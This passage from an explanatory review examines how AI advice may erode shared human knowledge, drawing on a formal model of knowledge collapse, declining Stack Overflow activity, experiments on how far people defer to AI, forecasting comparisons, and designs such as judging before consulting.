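| 2.34 | 5% | 98.5% | 94% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 87.4% | 95% | 0.83 |
| Above 3.24 | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 | Over 96% | Falls to 0 |

At first the AI saves people work and improves their decisions, and the shared stock of general knowledge is barely affected because 1,000 people were producing more than they needed. Once the AI's precision passes 2.34, further increases make people worse off because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the better advice, though they are still better off than without AI until precision reaches about 3.1. Just below 3.24, people get the general part of a decision right only 55% of the time, and above 3.24 the shared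 stock eventually falls to zero.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare has a single peak like this under a mild condition on what people know beforehand. The peak may be at zero accuracy, in which case any AI advice does harm. With an elasticity below 4, welfare doesn't drop suddenly, but it still falls towards zero as the AI approaches perfect accuracy.

### How far the best accuracy is from collapse

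As the number of people who pool their knowledge grows, the best accuracy tends to a fraction 1/α of the collapse threshold. For α = 1.2 this is 1/1.2, or about 83%. A rough calculation shows where the figure comes from. Let τ be the AI's precision. When τ is large, the reward for one's own work shrinks roughly as exp(−τ/2). With an elasticity of 5, each person's effort is proportional to the fifth power of that, exp(−2.5τ), and the pooled effort of I people is proportional to I × exp(−2.5τ). The stock collapses when pooled effort falls below a fixed minimum, which happens at about

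τ = ln(I) / 2.5

The best accuracy balances a gain against a loss. The gain from slightly more precise advice shrinks as exp(−τ/2). The loss from having less general knowledge is inversely proportional to pooled effort, so it grows as exp(2.5τ)/I. They are of similar size when exp(3τ) = I, or

τ = ln(I) / 3

Dividing the second by the first gives 2.5/3, or 83%.

Even very large populations are far from the limit. With the settings in the table, the best accuracy is 72% of the threshold for 1,000 people, 77% for a million and 80% for a trillion. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, but with strongly diminishing returns. Increasing the population from 1,000 to a million raises the collapse threshold only from 3.24 to 5.56.

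### Deliberately less precise advice

Acemoglu and colleagues analyse a remedy that makes the AI's advice about individual cases less precise by adding random noise to it. A regulator first withholds the advice completely, so that people have to work on their own cases and rebuild the shared stock of knowledge. Once the stock is safely above the tipping point, the regulator allows advice again but permanently caps its precision at the best long-run level. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) presents this to policymakers as a temporary moratorium followed by a cap.

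The cost falls on people who need good advice now. Suppose an AI with a precision of 4 arrives in the example while the shared stock is still high, so that no moratorium is needed. A regulator can leave the AI alone or cap it at 2.34:

| Generation | Decisions right without a cap | Decisions right with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 97% | 93% |
| 2nd | 95% | 93% |
| 3rd | 91% | 92% |
| 10th | 68% | 92% |

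The cap raises the first generation's failure rate from about 3% to 7%. If the decisions are medical, some patients get the wrong treatment so that later doctors will know more. The policy is proved optimal for average welfare over an infinite future, and neither these patients' losses nor even a moratorium of a hundred generations would lower that average.

If the stock has already shrunk, a moratorium speeds up the recovery. If the stock starts at 1, where the general part is right 68% of the time, the cap alone restores most of the lost knowledge in about four generations. A moratorium does so in one, but the people who live through it get 58% of their decisions right instead of 64% and work much harder. In this example, a moratorium is necessary only if the general part is right less than about 2% of the time. If effort were more elastic, the tipping point would be higher and a moratorium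 could become necessary sooner.

Kallel and El Louadi think a general cap is politically infeasible, because no developer wants to make its product worse and countries would struggle to check one another's compliance. They consider rules for single professions more realistic. A doctor would also find it hard to defend giving a patient advice that contains deliberate errors. Paying people for new information would address the missing reward more directly, and improving how people share knowledge would raise welfare without making anyone's advice worse.

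### Is advice useless without general knowledge?

The assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless on its own fits a doctor who must interpret an AI's description of a patient. It fits less well if the AI tells the patient which tablet to take and when. The patient can follow this advice without knowing anything about the disease, because the AI has already combined general knowledge with the specifics of the case.

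If context-specific knowledge alone could provide half the value of a decision, people would still have about that half after a collapse. The stock of general knowledge would also no longer fall to zero, because people would have some reason to work on their own cases even if the community knew nothing. But the stock could still become very small, since accurate advice would leave people little to gain from that work.

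In the formal model, the AI's precision doesn't depend on human knowledge, so after that knowledge collapses, the AI's advice is as accurate as before, but nobody can use it. Kallel and El Louadi expect the advice to get worse as shared knowledge declines, because AI systems learn from that knowledge. This is plausible where the world keeps changing, but it doesn't follow from the model.

### Can AI replace the missing knowledge?

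The main model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in two extensions. In one, more accurate AI also helps people pool what they learn, but the stock of general knowledge still disappears as accuracy grows without limit unless pooling improves fast enough. With an elasticity of 5, each extra unit of precision cuts people's effort by a factor of about 12, so it would also have to multiply the effective number of people pooling their knowledge by about 12.

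In the other extension, AI produces some general knowledge of its own each generation, which the paper calls synthetic data, so the stock of general knowledge can't fall to zero. More accurate advice still lowers the stock, and the paper concludes that its main results hold as long as synthetic data can't fully replace human knowledge.

That conclusion understates the effect of a small independent source. In the numerical example, people without AI add about 156 units to the stock each generation. If AI added one unit, the general part would be right 90% of the time even if everyone stopped working. An extremely accurate AI would then give a long-run value of about 0.90 per decision, compared with 0.80 for no AI and 0.92 for a well-chosen cap. A contribution less than 1% as large as what people add without AI would therefore remove most of the case for a cap. A community that barely produced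 enough knowledge to begin with would need a relatively larger contribution.

People could also be the source. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for including only identical people who learn for their own immediate benefit. Real societies also have experienced people whose main role is to maintain and pass on knowledge, and AI advice doesn't remove their reason for doing so. In the example, six or seven such people out of 1,000, working as hard as everyone did before AI, would supply the one unit. Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, is less optimistic that anyone will support this work, because markets already reward private prediction much more than checking claims and reasoning in public.

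AI already produces general knowledge in fields where a computer can check the answers. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, a search that found faster ways to multiply matrices, and recent systems that prove theorems using proof-checking software.

A computer alone cannot establish that a new drug harms unborn children, because someone first has to notice and record the affected births. So the assumption that AI adds no general knowledge, though already wrong for mathematics, may still be roughly right for unexpected side effects.

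AI can also help people contribute more for the same effort. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of an assistant that helps a clinician turn a difficult case into a publishable report. If enough clinicians used assistants that way, AI could increase the stock of shared knowledge while reducing the work that goes into it.

### Questions that no longer reach Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions, is the most studied case of people contributing less. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to those sites within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

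The decline has continued. The trade publication Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports 3,862 new questions in December 2025, 78% fewer than a year earlier. In early 2014, there were more than 200,000 a month. By July 2026 the monthly number had fallen to 1,442, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). AI isn't the only cause, because the number of questions peaked long before generative AI, as Poleg (2026) points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask*.

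A fall in questions matters less if the lost ones were routine, because yet another question about how to sort a list adds nothing to shared knowledge. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages, posted between November 2020 and November 2025. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of new questions was about 80% below its earlier trend. To measure difficulty, they used a language model to classify 54,600 Python questions, after checking the model against questions on which four human raters agreed. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total to 6.7%, and advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Topics that were rare before ChatGPT also made up a larger share of questions.

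These are shares of a much smaller total. If the 80% drop also held for Python, for every 100 questions expected on the earlier trend, basic ones fell from 33 to about 1 and advanced ones from 15 to about 11. So by late 2025 most of the missing questions were routine, but the site was probably getting fewer hard ones too.

The number of advanced questions on Stack Overflow has almost certainly fallen sharply. The site received about 75,000 questions a month in the two years around ChatGPT's release. If 15% of them were advanced, as in the Python sample, that is about 11,000 advanced questions a month. In July 2026 the site received 1,442 questions in total, so even if all of them were advanced, the number of advanced questions would have fallen by more than 85%.

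There is less evidence on the novelty of questions than on their difficulty. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) examines topic labels that first appeared after ChatGPT's release. These labels were on 3.34% of questions from people who had mainly answered questions before, compared with 1.90% of questions from people who had mainly asked them. This is a comparison between two groups, so it doesn't show whether new topics became more or less common over time.

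The same study found that habitual answerers posted fewer answers after ChatGPT's release. Habitual askers posted more answers, but these became more similar to ChatGPT's, and the people whose questions they answered accepted a smaller share of them. These changes arguably harm the shared stock of knowledge more than the loss of routine questions does, because experienced programmers share what they know mostly through answers.

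Smaller specialist sites may also be at risk. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) found that questions on a site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. A slump in cryptocurrency markets may explain part of the drop, since an earlier slump coincided with a 64% fall.

Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may also have moved their discussions to private chats and company documents, which these counts miss. In that case they are still learning, contrary to the model's prediction, but no longer publicly sharing what they learn. Either way, the next programmer with the same fault gets no help from them, unless an AI developer trains on the private conversations or the programmer's own company keeps a record.

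### Reddit and Wikipedia

Other sites have changed much less. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. It covered the six months after ChatGPT's release and the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts were not common enough to hide the declines that earlier studies reported.

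Ibrahim and Zaki also ran their analysis on 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found "effects" as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of community were already growing at different rates. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling at about that rate before. Earlier trends like this are a good reason to doubt the exact size of the early 25% estimate for Stack Overflow, but they can't explain the later collapse. A decline of 18% a year would have halved the number of questions by mid-2026, while the actual fall was about 98%. The main Reddit comparison ends in May 2023, so it is weak evidence about the effect of today's assistants.

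Wikipedia's losses are also smaller than some accounts suggest. Acemoglu and colleagues say that people read and write less there on subjects that ChatGPT handles well, citing *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025). That study compared articles that resembled ChatGPT's output with articles that did not. Among articles up to six months old, views and edits of the similar ones hardly changed after ChatGPT's release while those of the dissimilar ones rose, so the similar articles declined only relative to the others.

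*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) looked at 25 years of English Wikipedia, including the pages where editors set policies and organise their work. When ChatGPT came out, edits to those pages fell by 22% relative to edits to articles, and edits to the discussion pages attached to them fell by 25%. Discussion of the articles rose by about 11%. The study found no evidence that the long-term trends had changed.

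## How far people defer, and what it does to groups

In the example of the 1,000 doctors, each doctor knew how reliable the assistant was and gave it 80% of the weight. Real people rarely know this, and in experiments they usually move less than halfway towards the advice they get.

### Measuring the weight of advice

Psychologists measure deference by asking for an estimate, showing the advice and asking again. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

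weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A doctor who starts at 50%, hears 65% from an assistant and ends at 62% has moved 12 of the 15 points toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.8. The measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. A doctor who starts at 64%, hears 65% and settles on 62% for an unrelated reason gets a weight of −2.

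For people who weight estimates by precision, the measure also shows how good they think the advice is. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives the conversion:

perceived precision of the advice / perceived precision of one's own estimate = weight / (1 − weight)

A person who gives the advice a weight of 0.8 therefore treats it as four times as precise as their own estimate, and a person who gives it a weight of 0.4 treats it as two-thirds as precise.

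### How much weight people give AI

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Even advisers described as good typically got slightly less weight than people's own first guesses.

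People give AI advice about the same weight. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 investors chose a pension portfolio, saw a recommendation and could then revise their choice. The mean weight on the advice was 0.41, meaning that investors moved 41% of the way toward the recommendation on average. Of the 400, 77 changed nothing and 323 moved about halfway. The study also compared investors who had received different recommendations, and found that 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into their final portfolios. This is arguably the more useful figure for groups, because it measures how much of an AI's error would reach the group's average.

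If the 1,000 doctors gave their assistant an average weight of 0.41, the average of their estimates would be off by about 2.1 points. That is half the error at a weight of 0.8, but still more than six times the error without the assistant. If 19% of the doctors ignored the assistant, the same share as the investors who changed nothing, the average of their roughly 190 estimates would be within about 0.7 points of the truth. A committee that knew who these doctors were would do better to survey only them, provided their patients were typical.

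People defer slightly more when they think the AI is accurate and slightly less when they are confident in their own judgment. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged from photographs the probability that someone was over 21. Those who rated the AI's accuracy 20 percentage points higher gave the AI about 0.07 more weight, and those who were 20 points more confident in their own judgment gave it about 0.06 less. Differences by age and sex were not statistically significant.

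How much people defer to an AI depends partly on the subject and on when they see its answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people whose first answer contradicted an AI's switched 54% of the time when guessing someone's income, but only 33% of the time when predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. In Lu and colleagues' data on news stories, people relied on the AI more if they saw its prediction before judging for themselves.

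People can like an AI's advice without following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet their donations did not differ from those of people who had a human adviser or none. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, by contrast, people took longer to accept an algorithm's advice than a human's but agreed with it just as often. Surveys of how many people trust chatbots are therefore a poor guide to how much people defer to them.

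Most people in these experiments would probably have been more accurate if they had deferred more. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* notes that people partly adjust to an adviser's reliability but often give valuable advice too little weight. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes research that attributes this partly to an egocentric bias. But this reluctance to defer keeps private signals visible to others, as it did in the cascade experiments.

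All the weights above come from people who had to give an estimate before they saw any advice. People using an assistant normally ask first, and may never form their own estimate. People may therefore defer a good deal more in everyday use than in the laboratory.

### A test on real forecasters

*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, by Theodor Spiro, looked for signs that AI had influenced a real crowd, the users of Metaculus. People on this website estimate the probability of future events and can see a running median of everyone's forecasts.

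Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, for a probability on each of 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The correlation of 0.77 mentioned earlier is the average across the three pairs of models, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, but leaving out the 154 questions most suspected of this raised the average only to 0.78.

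This correlation overstates how many mistakes the models have in common. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose two people independently pick random probabilities between 40% and 60% for events that happen half the time. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99, because both forecasts are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Spiro cites much lower correlations for human forecasters, but those come from other research that used different questions. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

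The crowd was far more accurate than the models. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model (Claude) and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. But the models saw only the question and some background, while the forecasters could follow the news.

To test for influence, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each one, the study compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023, and fitted the equation

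shift = constant + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The crowd tended to move towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20, p = 0.007), but it might have done so simply because both were approaching the truth as news came in. When the regression accounts for this by including the outcome, the coefficient on the gap between the models and the crowd is 0.023, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.36). At that size, if the models were 20 points above the crowd, the crowd would rise by about an extra half a point.

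This is weak evidence that AI had no influence. If the true effect were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only about 23% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 1,300 questions, rather than the 500 Spiro suggests, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073. If a tenth of the forecasters had consulted an AI and moved 41% of the way towards its answer, the mean forecast would have moved about 4% of the way, well inside that interval. The median that Metaculus publishes might have moved even less.

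The timing also makes an effect hard to find, because forecasters in early 2023 could not have consulted models from 2024. The study therefore measures movement towards answers that nobody had yet seen. Metaculus users are also experienced, careful forecasters who were easily beating the models, so they are among the people least likely to defer.

Spiro also compared biases by subject. Before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models overestimated the likelihood of events in much the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87 across five of them. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but there were only about 60 later questions, so the change could easily be chance. If the earlier resemblance is real, the models probably learned these biases from human writing, and consulting one would confirm a forecaster's own mistakes.

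### AI forecasters catch up

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024.

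Metaculus avoids that problem by having people and AI forecast the same questions at about the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a tournament in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Points are 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A gap of 20 points means that the bots gave the true outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a gap of 0.26 means 0.3% less.

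This changes the case against deferring, because on questions about public events the best systems may now be accurate enough to justify deferring to them, even though everyone who does so shares their errors. But most people don't use those systems. The leading bots search for news and combine several models, and in spring 2026 the best bot that ran one model with a standard prompt came only 18th. Questions about petrol prices or elections also depend mostly on public information, and forecasting bots don't have access to private information such as a doctor's unpublished case notes.

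Adding more AIs doesn't replace a varied crowd. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models still make highly correlated forecasts. The best combinations used accurate models that differed from one another, and Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less like the others'.

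Combining the judgments of people and AI can still improve accuracy. The system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than the prediction-market consensus, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the consensus alone. The AI must therefore have picked up something the traders collectively missed.

### Wording, opinion and accuracy

A group that shares an AI can lose variety of wording, variety of opinion or accuracy, and people often cite studies of one loss as evidence about another. A thousand doctors who paste the same AI-written sentence around their own estimates lose only variety of wording. If they all adopted the same wrong estimate, they could lose variety of opinion and accuracy even if each described it in a different style. Opinions can also converge while accuracy improves, as when the doctors all defer to an assistant more accurate than their pooled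 judgment. To test whether the group has become worse at pooling what its members know, researchers have to compare its combined answer with the truth.

The best-known results concern creative work. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write creatively with or without help from AI. The help improved each person's work but made the work more alike across people, according to the summary in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond AI advice* (2026) cites Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), who similarly reported that ChatGPT made people's ideas less diverse when they brainstormed. These results are about variety of wording and content, not beliefs about facts. The WildChat study described earlier also measured the variety of what people wrote and didn't test whether they were right.

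Newer experiments put people and AI in the same group, and the results look better. Li and colleagues used a game in which players look for a hidden word and, after each guess, get a score for how close its meaning is to the hidden word's. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. In the mixed groups, a person or Gemini 2.5 Flash, chosen at random, played each round, and the new player saw the best guess so far.

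| Group | Different words per 100 guesses | Average best score in a round |
|---|---|---|
| People and Gemini | 58 | 87.8 |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 37 | 72.8 |
| Gemini only | 37 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.1 only | 29 | 64.1 |

The mixed groups also scored higher on average than groups of only people, although the human groups had caught up by the last two rounds. In the groups with only Gemini, the model stayed close to the hint in 99% of rounds, even when the hint was poor. When a hint had a low score, people tried something quite different, which gave the next AI a better place to start. Mixing two AI models helped less than adding people, and making a model's output more random did not improve its score.

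The word game differs from Doshi and Hauser's experiment mainly in what the AI did. Doshi and Hauser's writers worked separately, and each got help from the same kind of AI, so its tendencies could show up in everyone's work. In the word game, the AI took its own turns and people made their own guesses. People in mixed groups even used a larger share of unique words than people in all-human groups.

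The measured effect of AI on variety also depends on the comparison group. The mixed groups had more variety than groups of AIs but less than people who played all ten rounds alone. Those solo players used 86 different words per 100 guesses. One study can therefore report that mixed groups keep variety and another that AI reduces it, and both can be right. Timing also mattered in an earlier writing experiment by Shiiku and colleagues (2025), as described by Li and colleagues. AI groups did better than people at first but lost variety over time, while mixed groups started lower and gradually improved.

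### Which studies measure group accuracy

The word game comes closer to measuring group accuracy than the writing experiments do, because it has a right answer. But the players had no private evidence to pool, and they could see at once from their score whether a guess was any good, which doctors who are unsure about a new drug cannot do.

Abels and Lenaerts (2025) tested accuracy more directly. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they compared groups of 2 to 16 respondents, and mixed crowds of people and language models beat crowds of only one or the other. The models were more accurate individually, and the people were more varied. The same paper describes an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) in which language models became 17–28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast. Abels and Lenaerts's study and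 *AIA Forecaster*'s test on prediction markets both compared a mixed crowd's combined judgment with the truth, and AI improved the result in both.

These studies add an AI's judgment to the crowd's. They don't test what happens when people defer to the AI before their answers are combined. Lu and colleagues' news-story experiment comes closer to this, and the groups in it mostly went wrong when the AI did. Spiro studied a real crowd that was free to consult AI, but tested whether its forecasts changed, not whether they got worse.

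### Advice from one, three or five AIs

People can also consult several AIs at once, and Tsuchiya and Baba tested how many are useful. They recruited 260 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants gave a first answer, read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The AIs were simple decision trees, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote their reasons. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

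Three AIs helped more than one on the income and dating tasks. Accuracy on income was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of AIs made no significant difference for reoffending, and accuracy with five AIs was not significantly higher than with one in any task. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The AIs were all trees from a model trained on the same 500 cases, so shared errors may partly explain why adding AIs didn't help more.

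With a panel of three AIs, advice improved accuracy in all three tasks when the AIs disagreed. When they agreed, advice helped with the reoffending and dating tasks but not the income task, probably because people were already right about most of the income cases on which the AIs agreed. With five AIs, advice improved accuracy in every task when the panel split four to one, but in none when it split three to two.

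The harder test is the cases where someone's first answer contradicted the panel's majority. With only two possible answers, exactly one side must be right, so a coin toss would settle the matter correctly half the time:

| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AIs, all agree | 57% | 53% | 57% |
| Three AIs, two to one | 51% | 47% | 48% |
| Five AIs, all agree | 56% | 67% | 62% |
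| Five AIs, four to one | 75% | 37% | 49% |
| Five AIs, three to two | 56% | 45% | 38% |

*Share of final answers that were right after an initial disagreement with the majority*

Participants were often not much better than chance at choosing between their own answer and the panel's. Agreement among the AIs mostly changed how readily participants switched. In the income task, when all five AIs agreed and were right, people who had started out wrong switched 99% of the time. When all five agreed and were wrong, people who had started out right kept their answer only 20% of the time. With a three-to-two split, these figures were 31% and 68%. A single dissenting AI reduced switching from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. In a further test with 88 people, giving the AIs names, faces and a chatty tone made no significant difference to accuracy or switching.

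AIs agree more often on easy cases, so some of these differences come from the cases rather than the panel. The direction of the differences is still worrying because language models often make the same mistakes.

Tsuchiya and Baba measured the accuracy of individuals, but their figures suggest what could happen to a group. Suppose 100 people judge the same case, 64 of them start out right, and all then consult one panel of five AIs whose majority is wrong. If people keep right answers as often as they did in the income task, 13 will still be right after a unanimous panel, 33 after a four-to-one split and 44 after a three-to-two split. In all three cases, the group's majority switches from right to wrong. The majority would stay right only if people kept at least 78% of their right answers. Participants did that only in the reoffending task, when the panel split three to two.

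The real loss would probably be smaller, because people are less likely to start out right on cases that mislead the AIs. It would also be smaller if people consulted different panels, as the participants did, since those panels would be wrong about somewhat different cases.

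## Ways of consulting an AI that keep private signals

If advice from a panel of AIs leads a group away from the right answer, as could happen with Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, the group's better judgment can still be recovered from people's first answers, provided someone recorded them. Whoever builds an assistant, or decides how a hospital uses one, can choose whether to record those answers, who gets advice, what it contains, what the assistant asks its users, and how informative its answers are.

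### Judging before consulting

An assistant can first ask for a person's own judgment, store it, and combine it with the AI's answer afterwards. This guards against deference and avoids the need to subtract the AI's answer from people's reports later. Delaying the advice is not enough if other people see only the final answers. Lu and colleagues point out that a strong AI still sways people after a delay, so the resulting majority is hard to interpret.

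*Beyond AI advice* tests a rule in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has had no advice decides. The study applied this rule to ten existing datasets, with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. On all ten, the rule was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

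The gain comes from how the two methods settle disagreements:

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Advised person ended up right | Second person was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly stuck to their first answer, which is a mistake when the AI is right more often than they are. The second person gains 37 points on 21% of cases and loses 33 points on 13%. This averages to a net gain of about 3.5 points across all cases, roughly in line with the pooled estimate.

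As the 47% shows, though, people who never saw the AI's answer still tended to make its mistakes, presumably because the same cases are hard for both. When the AI was wrong, the rule was right 12 percentage points less often than people who saw its advice. The rule also did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations at detecting fake hotel reviews, a task on which unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

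The rule needs a second person in 20–49% of cases, so part of the gain comes from extra human work. A hospital could save its best doctors for that role. Everyone in these datasets also judged the same picture or text, so the study doesn't test pooling of evidence that only one person has. A second doctor who has never met the patient might outvote a first doctor who knows something important.

Most people use assistants for open-ended work, where there is no single answer to record. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, had 398 people write an essay on the four-day working week. For some, the assistant would discuss the topic but not draft text until their essay contained a position and a supporting claim. They spent longer writing than people who had an ordinary chatbot, and less time on a later task that involved finding errors in AI-written passages. Total time did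 not differ significantly.

They also asked the assistant more questions and finished the later task faster than people who waited just as long regardless of what they had written. This suggests that the thinking matters, not just the delay, although Su and colleagues recruited the comparison group separately instead of assigning people at random. All the writers worked from the same four summaries, so they had little private evidence to protect.

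Thinking before consulting an AI has a greater downside when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time wrote their best AI-assisted essays when they got access late. Under time pressure, those with access from the start did best. A doctor in an emergency ward should therefore probably ask the AI right away instead of forming a judgment first.

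Recording people's answers before they see the AI's advice can also show who has no evidence. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to judge 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. Anyone pooling the advised answers would count as informed nearly all the people who would have declined to judge on their own.

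### Leaving some people unadvised

Withholding the AI's advice from a few people prevents the immediate cascade that starts when everyone sees the same verdict. Suppose 1,000 people face a yes-or-no question. Each person alone is right 70% of the time, and the AI is right 80% of the time. If everyone follows the AI, there is a one-in-five chance that all 1,000 are wrong, so the expected number of mistakes is 200.

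If 51 people instead decide alone, without seeing the AI's verdict or one another's choices, and then publish their majority choice, that choice is right 99.9% of the time. The 51 make about 15 mistakes instead of 10, but the other 949, by following it, make about one instead of 190.

| People left unadvised | Expected mistakes among all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (everyone follows the AI) | 200 |
| 11 | 81 |
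| 21 | 32 |
| 43 | 16 |
| 51 | 17 |
| 101 | 30 |

The best number is 43, and it grows slowly with the population. For a million people it is only about 115.

These figures assume that the unadvised people make independent mistakes. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.2, their 51 judgments would count as about five independent ones, and the majority of five such judgments is right only 84% of the time. The other 949 people would then avoid roughly 35 mistakes instead of 190.

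In *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, the economist Daniel Sgroi (2002) examined what happens when a planner makes some people, whom Sgroi called guinea pigs, decide before they can follow anyone. Sgroi also applied the idea to firms, whose promotions can be seen as attempts to overcome the herd externality. Bahar, Arieli and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Issue Social Learning*, credit the basic proposal to an earlier model by Smith. In that model, the number of guinea pigs grows without limit as society grows, but their share shrinks to zero.

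It seems unfair that the 51 have a 30% chance of error so that others can have almost none. Taking turns would remove much of the unfairness. If the same 1,000 people face many such questions and a different 51 go without advice each time, each person's average chance of error is 1.7%, compared with 20% if everyone always follows the AI. Everyone would then have a reason to agree to this in advance.

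Bahar and colleagues describe a network in which some people decide independently without anyone selecting them to do so. A small group sees everyone else's choices, and everyone else sees only that group's. Many ordinary members usually decide before anyone in the small group does, when they have no choices to see, so the first member of the group to decide sees a large independent sample. Later people can copy that member. If the order of decisions is random on each issue, different people go first each time.

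The case for rotation is weaker when one mistake could be fatal, or when a doctor's turn without advice puts a patient at risk. If the decision can wait, the 51 could record their judgments, then see the advice before acting, losing only some time. But they might try less hard if they know advice is coming. Anyone told to decide alone can also open a different chatbot, and unless they say so, the published majority will look more independent than it is.

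### Evidence instead of a verdict

An assistant can also leave the conclusion to its user. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes *evaluative AI* as support that presents competing hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation. The aim is to keep an AI's mistake from spreading to everyone who consults it.

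Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, compared two kinds of AI help in a study of 450 people who had to report illegal social media posts under the correct provision of German law. One group saw a single suggested provision with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the arguments chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 46% for those who saw one suggestion. When the AI was right, the figures were 82% for those who saw the arguments and 87% for those who saw one suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance.

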